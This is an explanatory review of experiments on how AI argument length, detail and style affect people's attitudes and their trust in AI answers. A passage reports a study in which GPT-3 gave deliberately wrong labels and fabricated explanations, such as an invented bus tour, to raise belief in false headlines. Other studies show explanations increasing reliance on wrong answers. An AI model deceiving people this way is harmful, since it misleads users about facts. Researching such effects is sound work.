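# How the length, detail and style of language model arguments affect people's attitudes and values

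## What the experiments measure and how to read their results

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of text and writes replies to whatever a person types. People ask these programs contested questions about politics, health and morality, and the same program can answer in one sentence or argue a case over several screens with dozens of facts. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, researchers have run experiments to test whether such text changes readers' minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work and lists five factors that may affect how persuasive an AI is: whether it converses or delivers a single text, the size of the model, whether readers know that an AI wrote the text, the instructions the model receives, and personal tailoring. The list doesn't include length, which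 tends to change along with the instructions and the format, so its separate effect is hard to isolate.

### Beliefs, attitudes, moral judgments and values

Suppose a city considers closing its centre to private cars. A resident may hold a factual belief about the plan (it would reduce crashes), an attitude (how far they favour or oppose it) and a moral judgment (it would be wrong to shut out disabled drivers). These draw on the resident's values, which are general standards, such as fairness or avoiding harm, that they also apply to taxes, schools and medicine.

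An argument can change one of these without changing the others. The resident may accept the crash figures and still oppose the plan because convenience matters more to them. In one chatbot study that Noels and colleagues summarise, people came to doubt that eating meat is necessary or natural but still found it nice and normal. Learning a fact can sometimes change an attitude, however. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) told some Americans that foreign aid takes up about 1 percent of the federal budget, and support for aid spending rose by 6 to 11 points on a 100-point scale.

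A change in values is harder to show than a change in attitude. If the resident becomes more favourable to the car ban after reading about fairness, that is a new attitude to one plan. Evidence of a new value would be different answers to questions the argument didn't address, or a new ranking of fairness against other values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measures priorities of this general kind. Papers use the word "values" loosely, so it is worth checking what participants rated. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for example, analyses ratings from before and after a chat.

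Behaviour is a separate outcome, which some experiments record directly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for example, uses petitions. Other studies ask only whether a message seems convincing. Noels and colleagues treat such ratings as a proxy for opinion change, since a reader can admire an argument and keep the same opinion.

### The standard experiment

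Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. A participant, usually an adult who takes online surveys for a small fee, rates agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Many studies average several similar statements.
2. Software assigns the participant at random to an AI argument or to a control task.
3. The participant reads the argument, discusses the issue with the AI, or does the control task.
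4. The participant rates the same statement again.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' mean ratings at step 4. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with nearly 77,000 British adults.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before participants see the argument, so a difference afterwards must come from the argument or from chance. A before-and-after comparison within a single group can mislead because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Someone whose settled view is about 80 may click 92 one time and 76 the next. If researchers select people for their high first answers, many of those people will have answered above their settled view, and the group's second answers will be lower on average even without an argument. This is called regression to the mean.

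Regression to the mean can look very much like influence. In *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, Yu and Chen (2015) had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces. After each rating, the students learned that the average rating of 200 other students was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. When they rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved toward these unseen averages. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle the second time anyway, and the computer had tended to pair low first ratings with higher "group" ratings and high first ratings with lower ones. When Yu and Chen compared only faces with matching first ratings, the apparent conformity disappeared.

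In an unselected sample, random upward and downward changes in people's ratings roughly cancel. They don't cancel when a study admits only people on one side of the scale. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), for example, kept only participants who rated a conspiracy theory at 50 or higher. A control group selected in the same way moves back toward the average by the same amount, so subtracting its change removes the problem, along with any other drift the two groups share. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations, and its group in the "too far" condition moved only 0.18 points in that direction on a 0 to 10 scale. The control group moved 0.22 points the other way, so the effect was about 0.4 points, more than double the first group's own change.

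An active control gives the control group a task comparable to the treatment. Costello and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or medical care. Both groups therefore talked to an AI, but they differed in the subject and the argument. A passive control group only answers the questions, so the measured effect includes any effect of chatting itself. To measure the effect of length, a study needs to directly compare at least two argument groups, one given long arguments and one given short ones.

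### From group means to an effect size

Here is an invented result for the car ban, with 500 people in each group.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argument | 52 | 60 | +8 |
| Control task | 52 | 53 | +1 |

The persuasive effect is 60 − 53 = 7 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0 to 100 scale. The argument group's own change of 8 points would overstate the effect. When the groups happen to start with different average ratings, researchers adjust for the first rating.

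A mean shift of 7 percentage points (pp) could mean that everyone moved by 7 points, or that one person in ten moved by 70 while the rest didn't move. A difference in percentage points is also distinct from a percentage increase. Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 2.94 pp more persuasive than a written message, which they also describe as "41% more persuasive".

Comparing this effect with one measured on a 1 to 7 scale requires a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual answers spread around their mean. If the SD in the example is 28 points, the effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 SD. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result, a difference of 6.77 pp, or 0.25 SD.

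An effect reported in SDs depends on which SD it was divided by, which matters when comparing studies. If researchers admit only people above 50, the answers fall within half the scale, the SD may fall to 14, and the same 7 points become 0.5 SD. Dividing by the SD of people's *changes* also inflates the figure. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, final answers had an SD of 2.72 and changes had an SD of 0.92, so dividing by the second instead of the first would roughly triple an effect.

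### Intervals and power

A different thousand participants would have produced a slightly different result. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and a credible interval, its Bayesian counterpart, can be read in much the same way here. Using the second ratings alone, the interval in the example runs from about 3.5 to 10.5 pp. Adjusting for each person's first rating removes much of the noise. Jordan and colleagues found that it cut the standard error, which sets the interval's width, by about half. The example's interval would then run from about 5.3 to 8.7 pp.

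Asking people to rate their attitude before they read an argument can reduce the measured effect. Across six classic survey experiments, each run on three samples, Jordan and colleagues found that asking for a first rating shrank effects by 20 percent on average (interval 11.5 to 28.5 percent), possibly because some people try to stay consistent with their earlier answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no such general reduction, but the later work had far more data. A comparison of long and short arguments is still fairly reliable if both effects shrink by the same proportion. For example, true effects of 8 and 6 percentage points would be measured as 6.4 and 4.8.

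Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given true size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Jordan and colleagues report that reaching this for an effect of 0.20 SD takes around 1,000 people if the study has no first rating and about 200 to 600 if it has one. The gap between a long and a short argument will often be smaller than the gap between an argument and none, and halving the effect quadruples the number of people required. If a long argument truly moves people by 8 pp and a short one by 6, a study with 150 people in each group, a first rating and the SD from the example would detect the 2-point gap only about one time in four. Costello and colleagues planned groups of about that size, alongside a larger main group, to detect a halving of the effect, so their study could easily miss a smaller loss.

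"No significant difference" can describe very different findings. An interval from −1 to 1 pp rules out any difference of practical size, whereas one from −6 to 6 pp leaves open the possibility that length has a large effect. To distinguish these cases formally, researchers can use an equivalence test, in which they choose the smallest effect they would care about and check whether the whole interval lies inside that margin. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used a margin of 3.7 pp either way and estimated the effect of adding an AI label at 0.06 pp, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Because that interval lies well inside the margin, the result is good evidence that the label had little or no effect.

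A related mistake is to compare two arguments by whether each one had a statistically significant effect relative to the control group. Suppose a long message has an effect of 5 pp (interval 1 to 9) and a short one has an effect of 3 pp (interval −1 to 7). Only the long message's effect is statistically significant. But the difference between the two effects is 2 pp, and if the groups are the same size, its interval is about −2 to 6, so we can't tell from the data which message is better.

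### What "longer" and "more detailed" can mean

Word count is the plainest property of a message. Claim count is the number of specific statements, true or false, that somebody could check against evidence. Dividing claims by words gives claims per 100 words, and this can rise while the claim count falls. Compare two invented messages:

- "Closing the city centre to cars deserves serious thought, because streets belong to everyone who uses them. Last year's trial cut crashes by 30 percent, it raised shop takings by 4 percent, and eventually most residents wanted it to continue."
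- "The trial cut crashes by 30 percent and raised takings."

The long message has 40 words and three checkable claims, or 7.5 claims per 100 words. The short one has 10 words and two claims, or 20 per 100 words, so it contains less information overall but more per word. Published terms can obscure this difference. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, use "information density" to mean the total number of claims in a conversation rather than the number per word.

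Reasons differ from factual claims. "Streets belong to everyone who uses them" is a reason, but no fact-checker could verify it. A bare answer such as "Yes, close it" gives no reason. Tone can change from warm to blunt while the facts stay the same. The number of turns, meaning how often the person and the AI reply to each other, affects nearly everything else, because a seven-turn conversation normally contains more words and claims than a single message and also lets the AI answer objections. Reply speed also matters, because a person may read a pause as thought or lose patience with it.

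Researchers rarely vary length, detail or style one at a time. They randomise an instruction, such as "be brief" or "use facts", and the model changes several things at once. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling models to be more or less persuasive also changed how much they wrote. A trial of "be brief" is therefore good evidence of that instruction's effect, but researchers can attribute the effect to word count only if they know that the claims, reasons and tone stayed the same.

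### Guessing the purpose, and being paid to read

Participants may work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for it by telling randomly chosen participants the purpose of the experiment. Across five established designs and more than 12,000 people, knowing the purpose made no difference on average, and even a cash reward for giving the expected answer had no consistent effect. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also judges the likely impact to be limited. Where doubt remains, researchers can deliberately induce demand and measure how much the answers change, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) proposed in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*.

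Demand effects, in which participants guess a study's purpose and answer to please the researchers, are harder to rule out in AI persuasion studies than in most survey experiments. Mummolo and Peterson argue that ordinary survey experiments hide their purpose fairly well, because each person sees one version of a text inside a longer questionnaire. Someone who rates a statement, talks to an AI that argues for it and then rates it again can easily guess the purpose. Even in a field experiment with online political content, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 73 percent of respondents named effects on political attitudes as a likely motive for the study. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) suggests that demand effects may look absent only because online participants barely pay attention, but such inattention is less likely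 in a live conversation. Comparisons between two arguments are less vulnerable to demand effects than comparisons with a control group. A person who reads the short version does not know that a long one exists, so a wish to please should raise both results by similar amounts.

Paying people for their attention is the more serious problem for research on length. A long argument can work only on someone who reads it, and a fee makes up for most of the effort of reading. The participants are also practised at taking surveys. In the study by Jordan and colleagues, the median member of the commercial panel Prolific had taken at least 30 surveys in a month, compared with 2 for a panel that recruits by random sampling. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests some real interest. But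 Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain such demanding discussions outside a survey.

Paid readers can still drop out, and if a long text drives away more impatient people than a short one does, the two groups are no longer comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues lost under 4 percent of participants after assignment, and their main results held when they replaced each missing answer with the person's first rating.

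## What earlier persuasion research says about long and short arguments

Psychologists were comparing long and short arguments decades before language models existed. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) describes an experiment in which mock jurors read one, four or seven arguments from each side of a trial. The more arguments the prosecution offered, the guiltier the jurors thought the defendant, and extra defence arguments had the opposite effect. Later experiments found that, under some conditions, extra arguments made no difference or backfired. Two theories from the 1980s attribute these differences to how carefully people read.

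### Careful readers and readers who take shortcuts

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want correct attitudes but can't study every message they meet. Elaboration, their term for careful thinking about the points that bear on an issue, takes both motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the topic affects the reader personally, and ability depends on things like prior knowledge and freedom from distraction. Readers with both take the central route, where they check the arguments against what they already know, and their attitudes move toward the message if their own thoughts about it are mostly favourable. Readers who lack either one take the peripheral route and rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Readers can fall anywhere between the two routes.

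Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, makes a similar distinction. Systematic readers evaluate the arguments, which is more reliable but takes more effort. Heuristic readers instead apply a rule they have learned from experience, such as that people generally agree with people they like. Heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route, which also covers attitudes that change through mere association with something pleasant. Chaiken's account grew into the heuristic-systematic model, and she later argued that a reader can do both kinds of processing at once.

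In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that students were influenced by argument quality when the issue was personally relevant to them, and by the source's expertise when it wasn't.

In both theories, length can work in more than one way. Nine arguments give a careful reader more to evaluate and give a careless one an impression of strength. The theories therefore make a firm prediction only if researchers know beforehand how carefully people will read. The word "strong" is also a problem, because Petty and Cacioppo chose strong arguments by testing which ones produced favourable thoughts. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this makes it close to circular to predict that such arguments will persuade careful readers. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong'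 And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) discusses his objection.

### Three arguments or nine

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo published the classic experiment on the number of arguments. Undergraduates read an editorial in favour of making students at their university pass a comprehensive exam. Some learned that the exam might begin the next year, which would affect them, and others that it would begin ten years later. The editorial contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. One weak argument was that requiring the exam only of graduate students was like racial discrimination.

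Students who would not have to take the exam agreed more after nine arguments than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who expected to take it agreed more after nine strong arguments than after three, but less after nine weak arguments than after three. An experimenter who had mixed strong and weak arguments, or had tested only students who expected to take the exam and averaged the results for strong and weak arguments, could easily have concluded that the number of arguments doesn't matter.

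Chaiken's experiment four years earlier gave a different pattern. Her 183 students read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for a new academic calendar. Among students who expected to discuss the same topic later, six arguments moved opinion about 1.7 points further on a 15-point scale than two did. Among students who expected to discuss something else, the gain was about 0.8 points and not statistically significant. So the involved readers seemed to respond to the number of arguments, whereas in 1984 the uninvolved ones did so most consistently. But the difference between the two gains was not significant, so the data don't establish that involvement mattered. Students given six arguments recalled fewer than three of them on average.

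*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports another attempt, in which students in the high-involvement group voted on the questions for their own final exam. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, and neither involvement nor the number of arguments (three or nine) had a significant overall effect. This result roughly fits the elaboration likelihood model for involved readers, since moderate arguments give them little reason to change their attitudes in either direction, but under the same model uninvolved readers should still have found nine arguments more persuasive than three.

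### Length as a sign of strength or of bias

All these experiments changed the number of arguments. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) kept the number at three and changed the wording. They suspected that people learn the rule "length implies strength" because good cases often come with more detail. Their long arguments averaged about 160 words and their short ones 71 to 83, with essentially the same information in each. Students in a pretest rated the two versions as similarly strong.

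The participants were 120 psychology students, most of whom favoured protecting the environment. They first listed everything they knew about the issue and everything they had done about it. One to two weeks later, they read an interview with a graduate student who argued against environmental protection. The figures below are their opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, adjusted for their first answers. Higher numbers mean more agreement with the interview.

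| Prior knowledge | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Doubling the length moved the least knowledgeable students by about 1.5 points and the most knowledgeable by almost nothing. The most knowledgeable students responded to the strength of the arguments instead. Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to testing length alone, but each cell of the table represents only 8 to 14 people, and the difference in the effect of length across knowledge levels was not statistically significant (p < .17). Wood and colleagues also measured knowledge rather than assigning it, and knowledgeable students tended to care more about the topic. The result is a good hypothesis that needed a much larger study.

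Students with medium or high knowledge rated the speaker as more expert when the message was long, but they weren't more persuaded by it. The least knowledgeable students rated the speaker's expertise almost the same either way. Catapano and two colleagues tested whether saying more also has a drawback. In one experiment, 369 people saw a social media post recommending a brand of iced coffee for three reasons or for nine. Nine reasons made the writer seem more expert but also more biased. Ratings of the coffee rose slightly, and interest in trying it didn't change. In two more experiments, ten restaurant reviews by the same person were no more persuasive than one, and the reviewer again seemed both more expert and more biased.

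Catapano's explanation is that people become suspicious when somebody argues more than is normal for the setting. In the study, 84 percent of participants expected one review per customer, and suspicion rose as soon as a customer wrote two. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) describes the same two reactions as perceived expertise and perceived persuasive intent.

### When weak arguments dilute strong ones

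In this invented example, a reader rates how well each reason supports closing a city centre to cars, from 0 to 10. Two strong reasons each get 8. A longer message could add two moderate reasons rated 7 or two weak ones rated 3. If the reader adds the ratings, the response depends on their total, whereas if the reader averages them, it depends on their mean. In psychologist Norman Anderson's averaging model, the reader's starting view can count as one more item in the average. The last column of the table includes a starting view rated 2.

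| Message | Total | Average | Average with starting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong reasons | 16 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Two strong, two moderate | 30 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Two strong, two weak | 22 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

The adding reader always prefers the longer message, while the simple averaging reader always prefers the shorter one here. The reader in the last column has already reached an average of 6, so an extra reason helps if its rating is higher than that and hurts if it is lower.

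Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, compared long and short lists of reasons from real public campaigns. They showed 34 smokers either a US health agency's ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest, which concerned the most serious consequences. Inclination to quit averaged 3.90 out of 7 after the ten reasons and 5.36 after the two. That gap of about 0.8 SD is suspiciously large for such a small sample. In a bigger experiment, 223 online participants saw either the single best reason to attend the University of Michigan or a list of ten that ended with its many coffee houses. The single reason was more convincing, by about 0.3 SD. Yet 83 percent of Michigan students chose all ten when asked which version they would put in an advertisement.

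Their experiment on reasons to exercise links dilution to careful reading. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking intended to exercise more after reading three strong reasons than after reading ten mixed ones (4.99 against 3.66 out of 7). The other participants intended to exercise slightly more after reading the ten, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Adding weaker arguments to a strong one doesn't always dilute it. Two experiments in *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) compared one strong argument with the same argument plus three weaker ones. The weaker arguments raised support for renovating a cultural centre from 3.88 to 4.22 on a 5-point scale, but lowered support for a new railway route from 3.75 to 3.47. Obermaier and Koch suggest that the added arguments for the renovation weren't weak enough to dilute the strong one, because participants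 had rated them only 0.78 points below it, compared with 1.31 points for the railway. After two further experiments, they conclude that moderate arguments help a strong one and weak arguments harm it, which is the pattern in the last column of the table.

The explanation is plausible, but the railway result is weaker evidence than it looks because Obermaier and Koch used a lenient one-sided test. An ordinary 95 percent interval for the loss runs from about −0.03 to 0.59 points, which just includes zero. Some evidence also supports using more arguments when the aim is to correct a false impression. The Institute for Public Relations, in *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions*, summarises a study in which four to six counterarguments reduced belief in an ambiguous claim at least as well as fewer did, depending on their strength.

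### Complete arguments and new information

A message can also get longer because the writer makes its existing arguments more complete. In the late 1990s, O'Keefe studied this using meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. Messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive on average than messages that left readers to work it out. Messages that spelled out their supporting evidence and named their sources were also more persuasive than vaguer versions. The advantages were small, but they contradict the common advice to let people draw their own conclusions. They also suggest that removing an argument's evidence, source or conclusion is riskier than removing a weak extra reason.

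The political scientist Alexander Coppock explains persuasion mainly through the information people receive. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), he reports survey experiments in which Americans received facts or arguments about policies such as gun control and the minimum wage. People on opposite sides of an issue generally moved in the same direction and by similar, fairly small amounts. Suppose supporters of a car ban rate it 80 out of 100, opponents rate it 30, and both read that a trial of the ban reduced crashes. On Coppock's account, their ratings might rise to 84 and 34, leaving the gap between them unchanged. A theory of backlash would instead predict that the opponents' rating falls.

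Coppock separates such information from group cues. Learning which party supports a policy, for example, can push the two sides apart. Although his account isn't a theory of length, it implies that extra words should matter mainly when they tell the reader something new, and less once they repeat familiar points. AI conversations that contain more claims do tend to be more persuasive, although readers might also be treating a mass of facts as a cue.

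### Predictions for an AI that can write any number of arguments

A language model can produce thirty arguments almost as easily as three. Strong arguments eventually run out, so a long enough list will usually include weaker ones. Persuasion theories differ on whether these weaker arguments make the list less persuasive.

| Account | Extra words, same content | More strong arguments | Weak arguments added to strong ones |
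|---|---|---|---|
| Reader relies on length as a cue | More persuasion | More persuasion | More persuasion |
| Reader adds up the arguments | No change | More persuasion | Slightly more persuasion |
| Reader averages, including a starting view | No change | More persuasion, with shrinking gains | Less persuasion |
| Reader suspects over-arguing | Little change | Expertise and bias may cancel out | Expertise and bias may cancel out |
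| Reader responds to new information | No change | More persuasion if the content is new, for both camps | Little change unless the content is new |

Padding a message without adding new arguments is the best test of whether people treat length itself as a sign of strength. Adding weak arguments is the best way to test whether people add up the strength of the arguments or average it. An experiment that only tells an AI to write more does both at once, so it can't separate these effects.

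The setting should also affect the results. Experiments with paid, attentive participants may underestimate how much length alone impresses people skimming at home. How many arguments seem suspicious depends on what people are used to, so a reader accustomed to long chatbot replies may see nothing odd in ten arguments that would look like a sales pitch from a stranger.

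## Bare answers and explained answers on factual questions

When a question has a known correct answer, researchers can check whether people who trust an AI's reply are right to do so. A reply can be a bare answer, such as "The answer is B," but chatbots usually add an explanation, which makes the reply longer and gives the reader something to evaluate. Experiments that compare the two measure how much people trust an answer or believe a fact, so they are only indirect evidence about attitudes.

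### Three lengths and three levels of certainty

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of AI answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which appeared as a preprint and then in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. In the experiment on length, 179 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Two groups of 60 saw multiple-choice exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5 (released in 2022) or PaLM 2 (2023). The other 59 saw trivia questions with answers from GPT-4o mini (2024).

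Each answer came in one of nine versions, with three lengths and three levels of confidence. The bare version had about 9 words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The short version added a reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long version had a median of 64 to 115. At each length, the model was told to say that it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, whether or not the answer was right.

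People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and more confident still in answers with long explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measure the evidence with Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are if a difference exists than if it doesn't. The Bayes factor was above 100 for short explanations against bare answers and 25 for long explanations against short ones. Both are strong evidence that a difference exists, but they don't measure its size.

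More confidence is useful only if people place it in the right answers. Calibration and discrimination are two measures that help to check this. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If people are well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers they rate at 70 percent are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher ratings than wrong ones. In this invented example, a person rates four answers, and long explanations add 20 points to every rating.

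| Answer | Confidence, bare | Confidence, long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 70% | 90% |
| B (right) | 50% | 70% |
| C (wrong) | 60% | 80% |
| D (wrong) | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 55% | 75% |

Half the answers are right, so average confidence is 5 points too high with bare answers and 25 points too high with long explanations, which means calibration is worse with long explanations. Discrimination is measured by comparing each right answer with each wrong one. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four pairs (A over C, A over D and B over D), so the score, called the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.75 in both columns. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Unlike this example, the usual measure of calibration groups answers by confidence level and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

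In the real experiment, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.57 for bare answers and 0.54 for long explanations. The Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that length made no difference. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that people didn't get from the explanations.

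The wording of certainty did affect people's confidence. They trusted "somewhat sure" more than "not sure" and "sure" more than "somewhat sure", with Bayes factors above 100 at each step for all three models. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In this subset, calibration and discrimination were better than with the models' ordinary explanations. Honest statements of doubt can therefore help people decide when to trust an answer, but they didn't help people find the right answer themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model.

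Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people judged the explanations superficially and used length as a sign of accuracy. That fits the older idea that readers take longer arguments to be stronger. But the long explanations also contained more reasons, which people who knew little about the topic might reasonably have found convincing.

### How much a true or false label does without reasons

A wrong answer can change what people believe even when it comes without reasons. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 1,192 Americans 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then revise their rating. Half the feedback was deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only a label,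 "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

One false headline claimed that the healthcare organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive label was "TRUE", and the deceptive explanation added an invented nationwide bus tour. The average final ratings for headlines below are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

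| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Correct label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

For false headlines, a wrong label raised belief by 0.71 points compared with a correct one, or by 1.03 points when the labels came with explanations. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.01 points, or by 1.41 with explanations. In both cases, the bare label accounts for roughly 70 percent of the effect of a label with an explanation. The larger coefficients in the article's text for true headlines, −1.72 and −0.72, are interaction terms that have to be added to the coefficients for false headlines: 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01 for the label, and 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40 for the extra effect of explanations.

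The table also shows that adding an explanation to a wrong label moved belief a further 0.25 points in the wrong direction, for true and false headlines alike. That is a modest shift on a scale that spans four points, and it may overstate the effect of explanations in general, because Danry and colleagues generated several explanations for each statement and used an automatic filter to pick the most relevant and coherent ones.

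For trivia, explanations had no clear extra effect. A wrong label alone raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and a wrong label with an explanation raised it by 1.20. Danry and colleagues suggest that people are less invested in trivia and so accept a verdict without needing reasons. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, which could produce the same pattern.

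Longer deceptive explanations were not generally more convincing. When they argued that a true headline was false, each extra word went with slightly more belief in the headline, so longer explanations worked less well. For false headlines, length made no detectable difference. Danry and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the data and did not assign length at random, so it can't establish an effect of length. Logic may matter more than length, since deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when they didn't logically support their verdict.

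The title's claim that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones also needs some care, because it is based on how far people moved from their first rating. Honest feedback will often have confirmed what people already thought, which left less room for movement.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

People overrely on an AI when they accept its wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations make this more likely. In August 2024, 308 Americans answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Its replies came from ChatGPT running GPT-4o in July and August 2024. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies contained only the answer, and others added a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources or both.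 The figures show the percentage of people who answered correctly.

| Theta's reply | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| With both | 79.9 | 23.1 |

When Theta's answers had no sources, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points if Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 if Theta was wrong. In both cases, more people gave the same answer as Theta. Their confidence also rose, from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7 for right answers and from 4.92 to 5.47 for wrong ones. With explanations, the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer fell from 71 to 28 percent.

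The loss of 4.6 points is weak evidence by itself, since a rough 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 2. But explanations lowered accuracy on wrong answers by 8.7 points when Theta also gave sources, and the two losses together are unlikely to be due to chance.

On these figures, people do better with an explanation than with a bare answer if the AI is right more than about 30 percent of the time, assuming they would treat a more reliable AI the same way. Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. This explains why people agreed with 78 percent of the wrong bare answers but only 67 percent of the right ones. Overreliance would probably be lower on easier questions.

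Sources had a better effect than explanations. Adding them to a bare answer raised participants' accuracy both when Theta was right (from 67.2 to 73.4 percent) and when it was wrong (from 21.8 to 31.8 percent). Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who saw sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so part of this gap may arise because more careful people clicked more. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and invented or irrelevant links would be less helpful.

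Visible contradictions also reduced overreliance. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. When explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, 30.3 percent of people gave the correct answer, compared with 16.7 percent when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had such contradictions, and Kim and colleagues didn't randomly assign them, so those three questions may simply have been easier. Still, the result shows one way detail can work against a wrong answer, since an attentive reader can use the two population figures to reject it but would have nothing to check in a bare "yes".

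### Results with newer models

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) raised the same concern in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an earlier study using gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. They asked 80 people to judge difficult claims about facts in Wikipedia. Explanations raised accuracy from 59 to 74 percent overall, but when the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 35 percent, compared with 49 percent for people who had no help. The people without help saw no AI answer, so the drop combines the effect of the answer with the effect of the reasons given for it.

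Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a closer test in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The percentages are how often people judged an answer correct.

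| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| The model's full working | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the working | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

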